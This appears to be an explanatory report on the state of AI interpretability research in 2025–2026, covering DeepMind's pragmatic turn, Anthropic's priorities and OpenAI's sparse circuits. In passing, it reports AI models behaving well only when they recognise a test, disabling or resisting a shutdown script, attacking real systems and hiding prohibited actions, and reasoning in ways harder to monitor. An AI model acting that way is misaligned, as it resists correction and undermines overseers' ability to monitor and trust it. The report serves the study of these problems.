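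Reactions to Cammarata's essay ranged from enthusiasm to dismissal. In the news report on the essay, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, says that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the outlook for interpretability. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

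Hilton's figure is compatible with the 90 percent estimate, because a person could know the main job of nearly every neuron and still not know how thousands of them together produce an argument or a lie. Potts's objection is harder to answer without independent tests, since Goodfire did most of the work in favour of neurons and has a commercial interest in it. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's research during talks about acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it.

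A fair test of readability would score neuron poles and dictionary latents from the same layer of the same model in the same way. Raters would not know which was which, the examples would cover the whole range of activation, and the descriptions would have to exclude near misses as well as random text. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study that will test the 90 percent claim.

Testing for offshoots needs a different control. Researchers could show people pairs of meanings from the same neuron, mixed with pairs from two different neurons, and ask which are related. If people found links equally often in both, those links would not be evidence for recursive generalisation. Researchers could also train the same model from several random starting points. Natural offshoots should often appear together again, while arbitrary packing should combine different concepts each time.

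The most direct test of superposition is to look for cases like the car and the dogs, in which a model stores a concept only in a combination of neurons whose main meanings have nothing to do with it. Researchers would then have to show that later neurons read the combination, and that changing it alters the model's use of the concept while leaving the neurons' main meanings intact. Finding many such circuits in modern language models would support the old explanation. If a thorough search with methods able to detect them found almost none, Cammarata's explanation would become much more likely.

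## 2025–2026: how laboratories changed their aims

For years, the largest interpretability teams hoped to explain everything a language model computes, not only to find readable units in it. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had dropped this goal, and Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. Some researchers, including a group at OpenAI, still think complete understanding is the right aim.

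### What a full account would have to deliver

Sharkey and colleagues tie understanding a network to predicting its behaviour. By that standard, a full account of a model's reasoning would need more than a list of well-labelled parts:

- Its units would have to cover the whole computation, with nothing important left in an error term.
- It would have to show which units cause which others to become active, and how they produce the output.
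- It would have to hold beyond single prompts, unlike an attribution graph.
- It would have to predict behaviour that nobody has observed, so that a wrong account could fail.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* includes two of these requirements in its definition of the field, that explanations be causal and that they be falsifiable.

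Coverage matters most for showing that a model does *not* do something. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) recalls the old hope of reverse-engineering a model completely and so being sure it contained no deception. One well-tested latent can show that a model represents deception, but ruling deception out would also require knowing what is in the unexplained part of the model.

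In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues argued that dictionaries left too much reconstruction error and divided up a model's activations without explaining the mechanisms that compute them. They added that the field had no settled theory of what the correct parts of a network are, so nobody could tell when a decomposition was right.

### Google DeepMind: judging methods by tasks

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, explains why the team stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. The team had cut back its work on sparse autoencoders earlier that year. It now picks problems that it thinks matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It measures progress with "proxy tasks", which researchers can score on today's models and use as stand-ins for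 problems they expect with future ones.

Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often recognised tests and behaved well in them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from zero to about 8 percent. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. A year earlier, the DeepMind team would have expected dictionaries to make it easier to steer against such an abstract concept. The team mentions that the vector might also have contained something that directly encourages misbehaviour, but doesn't think this explains the result.

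The change came partly from disappointment with earlier work. The team spent the first half of 2024 reducing reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, but later felt it had learned little, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would make possible. It learned more once it tested dictionaries on tasks, where they often performed worse than simpler methods but were useful for generating unexpected hypotheses.

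The team also lists obstacles to complete reverse engineering that it does not expect to disappear soon. Features may be spread over several layers, and backup routes can hide the effect of an ablation. A model working as an agent reasons at length, calls tools and reads the results, so explaining one pass through the network accounts for only a tiny part of what it did. The team thinks networks have some clear structure that drives much of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Interpretability has succeeded with the clear structure but made little progress on the rules of thumb.

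The team recommends trying the simplest method first, even if it doesn't look inside the model. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a simulated computer terminal and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown did, the model always complied. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this clarification, so the explanation may not apply to other models.

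A proxy task can also mislead. A lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed at the task without achieving the real goal.

The proposal keeps more of the old standard than the word "pragmatic" suggests, because a proxy task can be any prediction that follows from a hypothesis about the model and could turn out false. The team gives up coverage, but still considers complete reverse engineering one bet among several, which researchers should judge by its results on tasks, like any other approach.

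### Anthropic: work that matters within 18 months

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described the company's aim as something like a highly accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal how a model works. He thought recent breakthroughs gave it a real chance of success, but worried that AI was advancing faster than interpretability.

Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team had historically focused mainly on understanding models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It was also continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of abstraction.

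One reason is that people may soon learn less from what models write. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The team wants monitors that inspect a model's activations directly, in case more of its thinking happens only there.

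The other main reason is that models have already misbehaved outside experiments. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up prohibited actions. Investigators then need to find out what the model represented when it acted and which parts of the situation influenced it. A partial explanation can often help them make progress, but a complete decomposition that arrives years later would not.

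The two companies' arguments differ on how useful a model's written reasoning is. The DeepMind team was impressed by how much it could learn from it, while Lindsey argues for urgency partly because it is becoming less reliable. If Lindsey is right, reading the written reasoning, which is the simplest method, will fail more often, and even a team that cares only about results will need better tools for reading activations.

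### OpenAI: models with few connections

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls its approach "a very ambitious bet". The researchers trained models that should be less tangled from the start, instead of untangling an ordinary model. In an ordinary, or dense, network, nearly every weight is non-zero, so each neuron is connected to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step, and gradually reduced the number they kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was non-zero.

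They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was held at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

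The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model writes.

A second circuit decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another checks whether the average is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.15 and a signal of 1 on each open bracket, the circuit would work like this:

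| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One |
| List inside a list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two |
| Long list inside a list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One (wrong) |
| Simple list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two (wrong) |

The numbers are invented, but Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the real circuit and then found them in the complete model. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. A full account should let researchers make this kind of prediction about new inputs from the mechanism itself.

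Gao and colleagues chose these circuits because they seemed simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time to interpret. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, so the researchers do not expect anyone to build a leading model this way. They hope to find patterns that also occur in dense models, or to train a sparse model alongside a dense one with bridges that translate between their activations. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar edit for another task had a weaker effect.

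A circuit explains one task, but its weights may do other things elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore tested single weights across the kind of text a model was trained on. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. If zeroing the weight raises the loss by 10 units and restoring it only where the rule applies removes 8 of them, the recovery is 0.8. To pass, a rule needed a recovery of at least 0.75 when the weight was restored only where the rule applied, and at most 0.25 when it was restored only where the rule did not apply. The rule could also apply to no more than half of all tokens.

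On text the rule's author had not seen, a short rule reliably predicted when a weight matters for about 15 percent of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and about 10 percent in a sparse model trained on short stories. The figure was 1.5 percent in a dense model with the same design as the story model. Sparsity clearly helps, and the many weights that are zero need no explanation. But even in models built to be readable, most non-zero weights have no reliable short rule, and the rules don't explain what a weight contributes.

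### Is a full account possible?

Whether complete understanding is possible is a separate question from whether it will come soon enough to be useful.

The argument that interpretability is possible starts from how much access researchers have. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists are not deterred from studying. Access to every weight removes many practical obstacles, but it doesn't guarantee that the weights have a short description, and a complete description too long for anyone to read would be of little use.

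Four days after the DeepMind announcement, Leo Gao, who also led the work on sparse models, published a personal case for continuing, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). Gao concedes that full understanding "might not even be possible", but argues that researchers can measure progress towards it. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests they can devise, so they can use weaker tests and gradually make them harder. Gao thinks that by building a fully interpretable GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, researchers would learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

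A commenter on Gao's essay doubts that this leads to full understanding, because AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than any person could hold in mind. Looking up only the details relevant to one question wouldn't give a certain answer, the commenter argues, because certainty requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. The commenter sees little difference between settling for well-supported answers and the pragmatic approach. Another commenter, a mathematician, asks whether every small region of a model's inputs might have a valid explanation even if no single explanation covers them all.

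The evidence so far is inconclusive. The low share of explained weights may reflect a weak method or a network without simple parts. If Cammarata is right that most neurons in large models are already readable, finding the units may be easier than critics think, but researchers would still have to explain how the units work together.

### Would it come soon enough?

The DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives particular weight to AGI arriving in two to five years. It would favour short steps with frequent tests even if AGI were 20 years away, because it thinks research advances faster with regular feedback.

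Replying to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that its way of choosing projects steers people away from fundamental discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. Others answered that most progress comes from modest improvements and that these could substantially reduce the risks from AI. The historical examples also give little evidence of how long fundamental discoveries take, which matters because the systems researchers want to understand are changing quickly.

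*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 essay, argues that when methods have to beat simple baselines on proxy tasks, researchers keep the ones that score well, whether or not they explain anything. This could happen even if every comparison were fair. A method that explains a small part of a model well may have no immediate use, and a steering vector can be useful when nobody knows why it works.

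Gao responds to the time pressure by arguing that shallow methods may not last. Someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when a new kind of model will break it. Similarly, a programmer can add print statements to a faulty program and guess at the cause from a few values, or open a debugger and discover several mistaken assumptions at once. This is a good reason to keep some people on the long-term problem, though it doesn't make their results arrive sooner.

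AI could change how long this research takes. One supporter of the ambitious approach suggests judging a research programme by where it could lead after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour. Gao and colleagues expect that circuits that explain complicated behaviour would be too large for people to study unaided, and that automated tools may have to interpret them. People would then need a way to check the tools' interpretations without redoing the work.
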